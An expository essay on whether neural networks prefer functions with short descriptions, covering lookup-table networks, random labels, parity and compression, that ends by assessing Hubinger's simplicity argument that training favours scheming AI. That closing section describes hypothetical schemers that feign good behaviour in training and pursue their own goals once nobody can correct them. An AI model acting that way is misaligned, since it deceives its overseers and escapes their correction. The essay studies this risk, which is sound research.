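So far, the rule and the table have appeared as two separate solutions. In *Learning and Memorization*, Chatterjee (2018) built networks that only memorize but still generalize. Each unit is a small lookup table instead of a neuron. It receives k bits from randomly chosen units in the layer below or, in the first layer, from randomly chosen pixels. The table has one row for each of the 2^k possible patterns, and each row stores the label that most often accompanied that pattern in the training set. Training fills the tables one layer at a time by counting, without gradient descent.

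The task was to tell the MNIST digits 0–4 from 5–9 in images with only black and white pixels. Chatterjee used five layers of 1,024 small tables each, with one more table for the final answer. A single table for all 784 pixels would need 2^784 rows and would almost never have a stored answer for a new image. The accuracies below are percentages, and guessing gives 50.

| Inputs per table, k | True labels: training | True labels: test | Random labels: training | Random labels: test |
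|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 81 | 81 | 53 | 54 |
| 8 | 89 | 87 | 60 | 51 |
| 12 | 99 | 90 | 82 | 51 |
| 14 | 100 | 83 | 92 | 51 |
| 16 | 100 | 66 | 98 | 52 |

With 12 inputs per table, the same network design fits most of the random labels, and it reaches 90% accuracy on new digits after training on true labels. Larger tables may do worse because they can give many images a row of their own. A table with 12 inputs has 4,096 rows for 60,000 training images, or about 15 images per row on average. Images that share a row share an answer, so the table has to store what many images have in common. A table with 16 inputs has 65,536 rows, more than the number of images.

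Small tables can do better than large ones on a task with a simple rule. Chatterjee trained networks of lookup tables to tell whether a point lies inside a circle, with the point's coordinates written as 20 bits. Networks of two-input tables generalized almost perfectly, while networks of ten-input tables fitted the training points perfectly but didn't learn the circle.

Chatterjee's networks of lookup tables also weaken one argument that neural networks learn patterns before noise. They need 12-input tables to fit random labels about as well as 4-input tables fit the true ones. Random labels are therefore harder to fit even for a method that only memorizes, so the same difficulty in an ordinary network doesn't prove that it treats real data differently. But the tables are filled in a fixed number of passes, so this result doesn't affect the finding that an ordinary network's validation accuracy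 peaks before the network fits its random labels.

Varma and colleagues note that their explanation of grokking assumes there are no solutions between the table and the rule. This seems to hold in modular arithmetic, where test accuracy can jump suddenly. They expect realistic tasks to have many partial solutions that differ in efficiency and learning speed, so generalization on those tasks need not come in a single jump.

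## Does fitting random labels refute a bias towards short descriptions?

Networks' ability to fit random labels doesn't refute a bias towards short descriptions. No short program produces those labels, so even a learner that strongly prefers short programs needs a long one to fit them all. A preference can show only when several functions fit the same labels. In experiments on such cases, networks do prefer some functions over others, but this only partly matches a preference for short programs.

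### A reasoner with a simplicity prior also fits noise

Suppose a reasoner gives every program of L bits a starting weight of 2^−L, so that each extra bit halves the weight. This simplicity prior is the basis of Solomonoff induction, an idealized method of prediction that Ray Solomonoff developed in the 1960s. The reasoner then sees the labels of 20 inputs and discards every program that gets any of them wrong. The remaining programs keep their relative weights.

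If all 20 labels are 0, many programs fit them. In a toy language, "always 0" might take 5 bits, while a program that lists the labels takes 25 (5 for the instruction and 20 for the labels). The shorter program then has 2^20 (about a million) times the weight of the program that lists the labels.

Now suppose the labels come from coin tosses. There are 1,048,576 possible lists and at most 1,023 programs shorter than 10 bits, so the chance that any of these programs fits is below one in a thousand. The reasoner almost certainly ends up with something much longer, such as the 25-bit list. A stronger preference for short programs wouldn't change this, because the same programs would fail to fit the labels even if each extra bit divided the weight by 1,000 instead of 2.

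The preference still affects the answers for inputs without labels. Suppose there are ten more inputs, and the 25-bit program answers 0 for all of them. A program that stores ten arbitrary answers for them takes 35 bits, so it has 1/1,024 of the 25-bit program's weight. But there are about 1,024 such programs, and together they weigh about as much as the 25-bit one. A reasoner that picks a program at random according to weight will therefore give patternless answers about half the time. So the disagreement on new images among networks that had memorized the same random labels doesn't rule out a simplicity prior either.

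Fitting random labels does show that networks aren't limited to short functions and that gradient descent doesn't try programs in order of length. Such a search would go through about a million programs to reproduce 20 coin tosses, and about 2^166,000 to reproduce the random CIFAR-10 labels. But networks fitted those labels in about three times as many epochs as the true ones.

### Random weights mostly produce compressible functions

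Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, tested whether untrained networks produce some functions more often than others. Their network took 7 bits as input, had two hidden layers of 40 neurons each, and gave one bit as output. A table of its answers has 128 entries, so there are 2^128, or about 3.4 × 10^38, possible functions. They drew 100 million random parameter settings and counted how often each function came up. Some functions appeared very often, though the same one would practically never appear twice if all were equally likely.

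They then wrote each table as a string of 128 bits and measured its Lempel–Ziv complexity, which is low when the string repeats earlier patterns. The probability of a function fell exponentially with this complexity K, and the highest probability at each K was roughly 2^(−0.38K). Yet when they trained the same network on 1,000 functions drawn at random from all possible functions, it fitted every one perfectly. A network can therefore fit arbitrary tables and still have a strong bias towards compressible ones.

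The bias also affected generalization. Valle Pérez and his co-authors trained the network on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested it on the other 64. They compared it with an unbiased learner, which picks at random among all the functions that fit the training labels and so can only guess on the rest. When the target was simple, the network found simpler functions than the unbiased learner and made far fewer errors. This advantage disappeared for targets of nearly maximal complexity. The number of training steps needed to fit a target grew only about linearly with its complexity. Drawing random parameters until one setting fitted would have taken exponentially longer.

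These results don't show whether the bias causes the generalization. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* by varying the strength of the bias. In their ten-layer tanh networks, larger random weights produce more irregular functions. At the smallest weight scale, any given complex function was rarer than any given simple one, but there were so many more complex functions that random networks produced all levels of complexity about equally often. The thousand 35-bit programs balance the one 25-bit program in the same way.

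Random networks with weights eight times as large mostly computed complex functions. Each of the simplest functions was still about 10^25 times as likely as the average function, but there were so many complex functions that together they were more likely. After training, these networks did much worse on simple targets.

Mingard and colleagues also predicted which functions training would find. They multiplied the probability of each level of complexity in random networks by the chance that functions of that complexity would fit the training labels. Their predictions matched the main trends in networks trained with a version of SGD. In this small system, most of the preference seems to come from the network's design and starting weights, and training mostly picks a function that fits.

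In another experiment, they discarded every function above a fixed complexity limit. When the target was more complex than this limit, the learners usually couldn't fit the training set. A network with such a limit would also fail to fit random labels, but a network that only favours simple functions can fit them.

None of this shows that short description is the property that matters. Valle Pérez and his co-authors found the same pattern with other measures, including the critical sample ratio, which Arpit and colleagues had used to measure how jagged a function is. In the Valle Pérez sample, the compressible functions and the smooth ones were largely the same.

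### Language models and the cost of a rule

Goldblum and colleagues looked for a similar preference in language models. They generated number sequences from formulas that combine the number 2 and the position i by addition, multiplication and whole-number division. For example, (2 + i) × i gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. They measured a sequence's complexity by the length of the shortest code for a formula that produces it. The probability GPT-3 assigned to a sequence fell exponentially as its complexity increased, and the preference for simple sequences was stronger in the largest version of GPT-3 than in much smaller versions.

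GPT-3 could have learned this preference from human text, so they also tested GPT-2 with random weights. It produced sequences of ten symbols, and those that repeat a short pattern came up exponentially more often than those that need a longer one. But a sequence can have a short description without repeating. For example, a short program can produce the binary digits of π, which never settle into a repeating pattern.

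The same researchers also tested whether the bias extends beyond the data a network was designed for. They turned tables about subjects such as flight delays into images, with one pixel per column, and small convolutional networks still generalized well on them. The trained networks could be compressed enough that a bound based on description length accounted for most of their accuracy.

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, tested whether trained networks choose rules as a good compressor would. For N training examples, such a compressor picks the rule with the smallest total of

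bits to describe the rule + N × bits needed per label, given the rule.

Suppose one rule takes 100 bits to describe and leaves 0.6 bits per label to encode, while another takes 2,100 bits and leaves 0.1. The second rule is 2,000 bits longer but saves 0.5 bits per label, so it gives the shorter total description after 4,000 examples.

Marty and his co-authors trained networks to sort handwritten digits into small and large ones. The colour of a digit also gave a hint about the label. Each image had a watermark that could improve the prediction further, but only if the network memorized many watermark patterns. They measured the description length of each feature separately, using data in which only that feature was informative. They then used these measurements to predict the number of examples at which a network would switch from colour to shape, or from shape to watermarks. The predicted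 and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976, although real networks switched gradually.

This is good evidence that networks trade the complexity of a rule against its accuracy. Marty and colleagues estimate complexity from the extra errors a network makes while it is still learning the feature, not from the length of a Python program. A rule therefore counts as simple if the network learns it from few examples, and the parity of 500 bits is extremely complex. They acknowledge that complexity in this sense depends on the learner.

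### Insensitivity to flipped bits

De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd, in *Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions*, proved a more specific result about very wide ReLU networks with random weights. For a long input of n bits, the nearest input with a different label is, on average, at least about

√(n / (2π ln n))

bit flips away. For 1,000 bits this is 4.8 flips, even if someone chooses the most effective ones. With flips chosen at random, the number needed grows in proportion to n, and simulations gave about n/3, or 330 for 1,000 bits. For a function drawn uniformly from all possible ones, the averages are one chosen flip and two random flips.

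Flipping any one of n bits changes their parity. The probability that a random network computes parity therefore shrinks exponentially with n, as De Palma and colleagues point out, even though parity has a very short program. Its full output table is also highly regular. The table starts with 0, and each step appends a copy of the table so far with the 0s and 1s swapped: 0, 01, 0110, 01101001.

They also remark that every function with this insensitivity has a short description. This can only mean short compared with the full table, which has 2^1000 entries for 1,000 bits. If the label is the sign of the earlier weighted sum of 1,000 inputs with random 7-bit coefficients, then by a rough calculation changing it takes about eight well-chosen flips on average. This rule is therefore at least as insensitive as the theorem requires, yet its description takes about 7,000 bits. The parity of the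 first 500 bits takes only 208 bits to describe, although it is more sensitive, since flipping any one of those 500 bits changes the label.

Training doesn't seem to remove the insensitivity. In networks trained on MNIST, the distance to the nearest differently labelled input still grew with input size as the formula predicts. Correctly classified images were also farther from a change of label than misclassified ones.

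The preference also depends on the network's design. Teney and colleagues found that random networks tend to compute simpler functions when they include either of two common components: residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, or layer normalization, which rescales the signals inside a layer. Multiplying internal signals together has the opposite effect, and the width of the layers makes no difference. They also built a network from sine waves that has no preference between frequencies. Gradient descent can train it, but they found it practically useless because it has no preference for simple functions.

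They then trained networks on a task with a short rule. Each input was a list of whole numbers from 0 to 15, and the label was 1 if dividing the list's sum by M left a remainder of at most M/2. For M = 10, the rule in Python is `lambda x: sum(x) % 10 <= 5`. For M = 4, it is `lambda x: sum(x) % 4 <= 2`, which is one character shorter but whose output changes much faster as the sum grows.

ReLU networks solved the task for M = 10. For M = 7 and M = 4, they could fit the training set perfectly but failed on new inputs, so they had learned a function other than the short rule. Networks with certain other activations solved all three versions once the experimenters tuned the scale of the signals entering the activation function. Program length doesn't explain either result, since all three programs are almost equally short.

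### Likely functions are short, but short functions can be rare

The coding theorem of algorithmic information theory connects probability with description length, but only in one direction. Suppose random weights produce a function f with probability P. An efficient code can give f a codeword of about log₂(1/P) bits. A program that contains the network's design, the distribution of its weights and this codeword can then reconstruct f. If everything except the codeword takes c bits,

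description length of f ≤ log₂(1/P) + c, and so P ≤ 2^(c − description length).

A function with a description much longer than c bits therefore can't be likely. But the formula sets no lower limit on P, so a function with a short description can still be extremely unlikely, as parity is. The formula also holds for networks without any simplicity bias, in which every function is about equally unlikely.

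The theorem guarantees very little for the 7-bit experiments, because c is probably larger than the 128 bits of the longest table. The exponential fall in probability is therefore an experimental finding. Valle Pérez and colleagues acknowledge that the version of the bound they use is not yet fully rigorous.

Joar Skalse, who has written two papers on this bias with Mingard, makes only the one-directional claim. In an online discussion, Skalse gave examples of short functions that fully connected networks can't "see". The simplest is the identity function, `lambda x: x`, which returns its input unchanged. A network trained to copy binary numbers using only odd examples doesn't reliably copy even ones.

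In those examples the last bit is always 1, so a rule that copies the other bits and always ends with 1 fits as well as one that copies every bit. In Python this rule is `lambda x: x | 1`, which is four characters longer. A programmer would expect the shorter rule, but a fully connected network has no built-in way to apply what it learns about copying one bit to another. Copying is also a smooth function, so smoothness alone doesn't explain the failure. Skalse mentions palindromes as a similar case, and suggests that much research on architectures is about letting networks learn more kinds of functions.

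Short programs that run for a long time are another problem. Goldblum and colleagues note that transformers spend limited computation on each input, so they can't run many short algorithms that would generalize well.

### Can another language remove the mismatch?

Description length depends on the programming language, so perhaps Python is simply the wrong one for networks. Mingard (2025), in *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, studies simplified networks that correspond exactly to logical formulas in disjunctive normal form (DNF). Such a formula joins several "and" terms with "or". The parity of two bits, for example, is

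(a and not b) or (not a and b).

For these networks, the length of a function's shortest formula corresponds to the size of the smallest weights that can compute it. Random weights are exponentially biased towards functions with short formulas, and weight decay strengthens this bias.

Parity has a long description in this language, because the parity of d bits needs 2^(d−1) terms, each containing all d bits. That is 64 terms for 7 bits and 2^499 for 500 bits. A bias towards short descriptions would then predict the rarity of parity in random networks.

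DNF does this because it is much weaker than a programming language, with no loops and no way to reuse an intermediate result. In any full programming language, someone could write a Python interpreter and add the one-line program for parity. Switching from Python to another full language therefore lengthens the shortest program for parity by at most the size of the interpreter, however many input bits there are. The description of parity can grow exponentially only if we give up the generality of Kolmogorov complexity.

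Changing the description language does not give random labels a short description, because the counting argument applies to every language fixed before the labels are drawn, including DNF and any language designed around convolutional networks.

Changing the language also can't make description length predict training time. In the earlier comparison, gradient descent could fit coin-toss labels fairly quickly on the high-dimensional sphere but practically never on the circle. Yet in any language chosen in advance, the descriptions of the two lists of labels almost certainly have about the same length. A suitable language can therefore remove the mismatch between description length and training time for short functions that are hard to learn, but not for long lists that are easy to fit.

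### Deep learning as program synthesis

In the essay *Deep learning as program synthesis*, Furman (2026) argues for a bias towards short programs. Program synthesis means searching for a program that fits given data. Furman hypothesises that training does this feasibly, by finding simple programs made of reusable parts. On this view, a fairly simple program can label real photographs correctly, and training finds it. No simple program fits random labels, so training produces a lookup table. The reasoner with the 20 coin tosses gives the same reply.

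Furman's clearest example is a small transformer that learns addition modulo 113. Researchers who took the trained network apart found that it places each number at an angle on a circle and adds the angles. It then scores every possible answer c with terms of the form

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113),

for a few whole numbers k. All these terms reach their maximum together only when c is correct. Furman also cites an image classifier that detects cars by combining detectors for windows, wheels and bodywork. Furman admits that such clean results are rare, and that they show what networks can learn, not what they usually learn.

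In the comments, a reader called Mixa recalled an experiment in which a network had trouble learning a function that a compact program can compute. The network received k images, each with an easy question such as the angle of a line, and had to give the parity of the k answers. When it was trained only on the final parity, learning stopped at around k = 4. When training also included the answer for each image, the network could learn up to k = 20.

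Furman agreed that parity is easy for an ideal Bayesian reasoner and hard for SGD, and gave pseudorandom functions as another example. A pseudorandom function is a short program with a secret key, and no efficient method can distinguish its outputs from random ones. If SGD could learn these functions in a reasonable time, it would break modern cryptography. A Bayesian reasoner with unlimited computing power could find them, because a large enough network can contain the program and the key.

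Parity is easy for a Bayesian reasoner even though random networks almost never compute it, because a low starting weight only delays learning. Each random example removes, on average, half the weight of the functions that do no better than guessing, so a function with starting weight 2^−m overtakes them after slightly more than m examples. The network with 501 hidden neurons that computes the parity of 500 bits out of 1,000 has about 502,000 parameters. If every setting of 32 bits per parameter were equally likely, m would be at most about 16 million. It would be feasible to obtain that many examples, but no computer could go through all the settings.

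Another commenter, Artemy, objected that a network is itself a program, and that all networks with the same architecture have the same length (the number of parameters times their precision), so the claim should be about simple functions rather than short programs. Furman answered that gradient descent works on a particular implementation, and that two networks which compute the same function can change differently in further training. Some parts of a network may also do nothing, such as neurons that never switch on, so the program it effectively runs can be much shorter than its list of parameters. But Furman concedes that nobody has yet defined this effective program precisely.

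Artemy also doubted that the bias could be universal, because the choice of architecture and data augmentation affects how well networks generalize. A third commenter noted that changing the description language can make any complex thing simple, though no language can do this for most labelings at once.

Furman thinks there is a good chance that the Bayesian account is about 80% of the explanation, and that the path of training supplies the rest. This is reasonable, but weaker than claiming that networks prefer short programs. It predicts that networks will find programs that gradient descent can build up in steps, each of which improves the predictions. Some short programs, such as the one for parity, can't be built up this way.

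### Which observations would separate the positions?

A learner that favours short programs and one that favours smooth functions would both end up memorising random labels, so fitting them can't show which bias a network has. Grokking doesn't show this either, because in modular addition the short rule is also smooth once the numbers lie on a circle, and it needs smaller weights than a lookup table.

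A better test would use training data that a short, jagged rule and a long, smooth rule fit equally well. One could draw random inputs of 1,000 bits and keep only those for which the parity of the first 500 bits agrees with the sign of the weighted sum. About half the inputs would remain, and both rules would fit all of them, although the parity rule takes 208 bits to describe and the weighted sum about 7,000. The rules disagree on the discarded inputs, so testing the network on those would show which rule it had learned. A network that preferred short Python programs would learn parity, and one that preferred smooth functions would learn the weighted sum. Gradient descent learns weighted sums easily and large parities hardly at all, so the network would almost certainly learn the weighted sum.

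A defender of the simplicity prior could reply that training had only failed to find the parity rule. One could test this by starting the network with weights that already compute parity and continuing to train it on the same data with weight decay. If the network kept the rule, the defender would be right. If it drifted to the weighted sum, training would have moved it from a short description to a long one. In a related test, Teney and colleagues started gradient descent from a complex function in an architecture biased towards simple ones, and training did not end in a complex solution.

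For untrained networks, one could compare 7-bit functions whose tables are equally compressible but which differ in how many input bits must be flipped to change the output. If only compressibility mattered, random weights would produce these functions about equally often. The theorem by De Palma and his co-authors suggests that the less sensitive functions will be far more common, although it concerns long inputs.

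The view that networks favour short descriptions in a language of their own is testable only if someone fixes the language before training. The length of the shortest DNF formula meets this condition because it depends only on the function. If the measure is instead how quickly the same network learns a function, the functions it rates as simple are easy for that network by definition. To test the view, such a measure has to predict something else. Marty and his co-authors did this by applying one to separate features to predict when a network would switch between them.

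## What does this mean for the argument that training favours scheming AI?

Training doesn't always prefer functions with short descriptions, since gradient descent easily learns some long rules and fails to learn some short ones. This weakens the simplicity argument for schemers, which assumes such a preference, but it doesn't show that training avoids schemers.

### The argument step by step

In *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), Hubinger considers AI systems that fully understand what their designers want. One such system might want the same thing. Another might be a schemer that wants gold coins, and behaves well only so that it can pursue them later, when nobody can correct it. Both behave identically in training and get the same reward, so something other than reward must determine which one training produces. The argument then has four steps:

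1. Many goals would motivate scheming, because almost any long-term goal is easier to achieve with more power.
2. Some of these goals have short descriptions, while a description of what the designers want may be long.
3. Training prefers functions with short descriptions.
4. Training therefore tends to produce schemers.

To compare lengths, Hubinger divides a system into a model of the world, a procedure for finding actions that achieve a goal, and the goal itself. Every candidate needs much the same world model and search procedure, so any difference in length comes from the goal. If the designers want something more complicated than "gold coins", the aligned system's goal gets longer, but the schemer's goal can stay that short.

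Hubinger presents this division as a simplification. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), doubt that trained networks will have a separate place for a goal. A search procedure that could serve any goal has to keep information useless for the current task, so they expect training to produce something more specialized. If they are right, the length of a goal may not be a separate part of the system's length.

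### Code length or number of parameters

Hubinger measures the simplicity of a network's algorithm by code length, the number of bits it would take to write the algorithm in a language such as Python. Carlsmith objects that this number depends on the language, and that nobody has shown that the differences between languages are too small to matter here. The measure also assumes that the network has an algorithm that can be written more briefly than a list of its weights.

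Carlsmith often uses a different measure, the number of parameters the network needs to encode the algorithm. This avoids having to choose a language. It also suggests why training might favour simpler algorithms, because an algorithm that uses fewer parameters leaves more for other tasks, which can increase the reward.

Some definitions of simplicity would make the argument empty. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) points out that any probability distribution can count as a preference for simplicity, because one can always design a code that gives likelier outcomes shorter codewords. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) makes the same point about predictors. If "simple" just means "likely to come out of training", training favours simple goals whichever goals it produces, so here too someone has to fix the measure of simplicity in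 advance.

### Does training prefer short descriptions?

We can't answer this question from networks fitting random labels, because no short program fits those labels. The earlier comparison between two rules is more informative. Gradient descent learns the weighted sum of 1,000 inputs, which takes about 7,000 bits to describe, but not the parity of the first 500 input bits, which takes only 208 bits to describe. If code length determined what training learns, the parity rule would be easier to learn.

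Counting parameters doesn't give the right prediction either. The weighted sum needs about 1,000 parameters. A deep ReLU network can compute the parity with only 555 non-zero ones:

- One neuron adds up the 500 bits, which gives a whole number from 0 to 500.
- The next layer subtracts 256 and drops the minus sign, if there is one. The result is at most 256, and it is odd exactly when the sum was odd.
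- Further layers do the same with 128, 64, 32, 16, 8, 4 and 2, which leaves 0, 1 or 2.
- A last layer subtracts 1 and drops the sign, which gives 0 if the sum was odd and 1 if it was even. The output neuron swaps these two values.

Each subtraction takes two neurons and at most six parameters. The theorem about parity gradients applies to every architecture, so ordinary training would almost certainly not find these weights. Carlsmith leaves open exactly how to count parameters, but a simple count fails in this case.

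In an online discussion of the argument, one commenter suggested that gradient descent finds functions with a small norm rather than a short description. A function's norm measures its size and, in the cases relevant here, also increases with its steepness. The earlier quantity yᵀH⁻¹y, which predicts how far the weights of a very wide network must move, is the square of such a norm. It is moderate for the weighted sum and enormous for the parity, so the commenter's view gives the right prediction in this example.

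Another participant had argued that functions with short descriptions fill more of the space of possible parameters, so a search from a random starting point is more likely to find them. The commenter replied with the example of a model that is a single square table of numbers. Almost no such table has a description shorter than the list of its entries, so a random search is very unlikely to find one that does. The participant's argument therefore needs further assumptions about the network.

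A recent theorem suggests that small weights and short programs may be more closely related than this. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, studies looped networks, which apply the same layers repeatedly and can run any computer program. Each weight is a whole multiple of a fixed step. Counted in these steps, the smallest total weight that can compute a function with a long description of K bits is about

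K / log₂ K.

For a million bits, that is about 50,000 steps. The logarithm arises because both the position and the value of a non-zero weight carry information. If training with weight decay found the best balance between small errors and small weights, it would therefore favour short programs in the ordinary sense.

But Musat's result concerns only this best possible outcome, and Musat stresses that it doesn't describe how training proceeds. On parity, gradient descent can end up far from the shortest program that fits. Musat also finds that independently drawn random weights don't reproduce the preference in very large looped networks, which almost always have either a large total weight or no output. The theorem makes a preference for short programs more plausible for some future architectures and training methods, but it doesn't establish one for current training.

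### How much would a shorter goal save?

Even if training prefers short descriptions, the schemer's advantage may be small. Carlsmith first estimates how many parameters a whole concept takes. Suppose a model with a trillion parameters devotes at most 1% of them to 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty. Each concept then takes at most a million parameters on average. Even if the schemer's goal took only one parameter, leaving out honesty would save at most a millionth of the model's parameters.

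To pass as honest, however, a schemer has to understand honesty, so its world model needs the concept anyway. An honest model needs extra parameters only to make the concept a goal, and a pointer to the concept might be enough. Carlsmith supposes that the model has 2^50 concepts, about a million billion, so 50 bits are enough to give each one its own address. At one parameter per bit, pointing to a schemer's goal instead of an average one saves at most 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of the model.

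The saving is even smaller at measured storage rates. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) summarizes earlier measurements as 2 to 4 bits per parameter, so 50 bits would take 13 to 25 parameters. At the same rate, the million parameters allowed for honesty could store 2 to 4 million bits, or up to half a megabyte, which seems generous for one concept. These rates come from models that memorized facts and random sequences, so they are only a rough guide to how many parameters a goal would need.

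Carlsmith thinks the best version of the simplicity argument is about pointers. A model might keep its concepts in a numbered list, with what the designers want at number 12,634 and reward at number 35,364. If any of the first 100 concepts would do as a schemer's goal, that goal's address takes 7 bits instead of 14 or 16. The schemer then saves 7 to 9 bits, or two to five parameters at the measured rates. Carlsmith points out that the schemer's additional reasoning, about when to behave well and when to stop, might need extra parameters. A handful of them would cancel the saving. Hubinger expects this reasoning to use more computation at run time, not extra weights.

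Whether 50 bits is a small advantage depends on how simplicity affects training. If simplicity matters only because it frees parameters for other uses, a few dozen parameters in a trillion hardly matter. But under a simplicity prior, where each extra bit halves the probability, a goal that is 50 bits shorter is about a million billion times as likely. Hubinger measures the problem in bits for this reason. A disadvantage of 10 bits for the aligned system might be fairly easy to overcome, while 10,000 bits might require fundamentally different training. He doesn't know which figure is closer.

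The argument also has an odd implication for what schemers would want. Suppose "maximize hydrogen" is the simplest long-term goal for a system with a detailed world model. If training selects strongly for simplicity and the path it takes doesn't matter, it should produce a system that wants to maximize hydrogen, even if every training task was about gold coins. Carlsmith is sceptical of this, and the parity results are another reason for doubt, because gradient descent can't learn a function it has no way of approaching, however short the function's description. Overall, Carlsmith thinks that schemers can probably have simpler goals than other systems, but that the difference may be quite small.

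### Would the same reasoning predict overfitting?

Belrose and Pope parody a related argument, which expects schemers simply because more goals lead to scheming than to honest good behaviour. By the same reasoning, they say, networks should always overfit, because far more functions fit the training data and fail on other data than fit it and generalize.

One network learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 of the 100 million possible problems. There are 19,999 possible answers, and almost every function that gets those 992 problems right gets nearly all the others wrong, yet the network generalized. Researchers have rewarded errors on held-out data to produce networks that fit their training data and fail elsewhere, but ordinary training doesn't usually find such networks.

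The parody also has a simplicity version, in which training should favour overfitting because a network that overfits can give the same answer to every new problem, which is simpler than adding. This version is less convincing because it leaves out the bits needed to store the training answers. Each of the 992 answers takes about 14 bits, so the table takes about 14,000 bits, while `lambda a, b: a + b` takes 144. Carlsmith similarly objects that fitting the training data and then switching to a different function doesn't seem simple.

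Hubinger replied in the comments on the essay that one should count programs, not functions. Suppose some data points lie on a line. Only one line passes through them, but many functions memorize the points and do something arbitrary elsewhere. If each program is a file of 1,000 bits and the line takes 100 of them, the other 900 can contain anything, such as comments, so 2^900 files compute the line. If memorizing the points takes 400 bits, only 600 are left to determine what happens elsewhere, which gives 2^600 files. The line therefore has 2^300 times as many files, so counting programs predicts generalization.

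Hubinger then applies the same count to schemers. Say that the aligned goal takes 30 bits to specify, while specifying that a goal is long-term takes 20 bits and choosing a particular long-term goal takes 15 more. Each schemer's goal is then 5 bits longer than the aligned goal, but there are 2^15 of them, so together they are 1,024 times as likely. Schemers are more likely in total whenever specifying "some long-term goal" takes fewer bits than specifying the aligned goal. Hubinger acknowledges that one could dispute the assumption that it does.

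This is a good answer to the parody, because it shows that a counting argument for schemers need not also predict overfitting. However, it assumes that training favours functions with many programs, and one of the essay's authors saw no reason why reasoning about such programs should apply to neural networks. The line doesn't settle this, because it is both short and smooth. The parity and the weighted sum are a better test, because the parity has the shorter description but the weighted sum is smoother. By Hubinger's count, the parity leaves about 6,800 more bits free and so should be favoured by a factor of 2^6,800, but gradient descent learns the weighted sum. Hubinger would rather count actual parameter settings, but thinks we don't yet understand them well enough.

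Carlsmith defends a looser version of the counting argument for cases where we know little about what training favours. Suppose Bob ate out in a town with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. If we know nothing about Bob's tastes, a Chinese restaurant is a reasonable guess. Carlsmith thinks it was likewise reasonable to take overfitting seriously before anyone had evidence against it. Better evidence about training could also outweigh the counting argument for schemers.

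Belrose and Pope think such evidence already exists. They point out that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change slowly, while a schemer has to change its behaviour dramatically when subtle cues suggest that it can escape. This inference seems hasty. Fourier features made sharp changes easy to learn by moving similar inputs apart, and the layers of a deep network can do something similar. Two nearly identical inputs may be far apart in the network's internal representation, so a function that changes fairly slowly across that representation can still give them very different outputs.

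### Long goals and equally good candidates

*You Are What You Eat* (2025) raises a more general worry about simplicity. Human values involve many special rules, exceptions and fine distinctions, so training might replace them with something simpler, even if the data single out the right behaviour. Length alone is a poor reason to expect this. If a full account of the desired behaviour filled 2,000 pages of 3,000 characters each, it would take up 48 million bits without compression. At 2 bits per parameter, storing it would take 24 million parameters, or 0.0024% of a trillion-parameter model.

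But the training data would have to supply those bits. A verdict of "good" or "bad" carries at most one bit, so a model that learned only from such verdicts would need at least 48 million of them, unless the text can be compressed. Language models have an advantage because they learn much about human values from ordinary text before anyone rewards them for good behaviour.

The experiments with random labels add little evidence about whether training favours scheming, because a network can fit a table without acquiring a goal. A goal guides behaviour in new situations, but networks that had memorized the same random labels gave different answers on new images. A system could also learn thousands of approved responses without adopting what they have in common as a goal. The long rules that networks apply to new inputs, such as weighted sums and random teacher networks, are better evidence.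 But the training examples in those experiments showed the correct output directly, and nothing in the experiments corresponds to a system that behaves well for the wrong reason.

Networks can learn long functions, but length may still affect which function they learn. The schemer and the aligned system in Hubinger's example get the same reward, so even a weak bias towards shorter functions could decide between them. In the earlier experiment on copying odd numbers, two rules also fitted all the examples, but the network didn't reliably follow the shorter one.

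### Which goals get a strong training signal?

How easily a network learns a function depends on how strongly the gradient points towards it, and the experiments on labels and parities don't measure how strongly it points towards particular goals. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) starts from what training rewards and treats simplicity as one of several further influences. In this model, schemers compete with systems that want reward for its own sake, which also behave well in training, and with systems that have a mix of narrower motives, which can behave well too.

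Simplicity might favour both schemers and reward-seekers over a patchwork of motives, because a single motive can cover every situation. Between those two, schemers are favoured by the number of possible goals that lead to scheming, while reward-seekers are favoured by a preference for less computation, since they don't have to work out why reward is useful. So even if training did prefer short descriptions, that wouldn't settle which kind of AI it produces.

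*Physics of RL* (2026) uses a toy mathematical model to show that reasoning about reward can start out very unlikely and still dominate after training if the tasks are diverse enough. Training reinforces a motive in every task where it helps, much as corrections from different examples add up when they share a pattern. But the model is about reward-seeking, so it doesn't show that a schemer's long-term goal would benefit in the same way.

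Hubinger also has an argument that training favours schemers which doesn't rely on short descriptions. Early in training, a system might acquire a rough goal such as collecting gold coins. Once the system understands how training works, gradient descent can make it a schemer just by extending that goal into the distant future. The system then has a reason to do whatever training rewards, so its performance improves at once.

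The evidence on long functions doesn't refute this argument, but the parity, where partial progress brings no improvement, suggests checking whether partial steps towards scheming improve performance. Training could move towards scheming step by step if a slightly longer-term goal already helps, but it may never get there if performance improves only once the model has the goal, understands training and plans to behave well. Hubinger expects the understanding and planning ability to develop anyway, because they are useful for other tasks, which would leave only the goal to change. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) treats the emergence of undesirable long-term goals as the most uncertain of the three factors behind this kind of deception.
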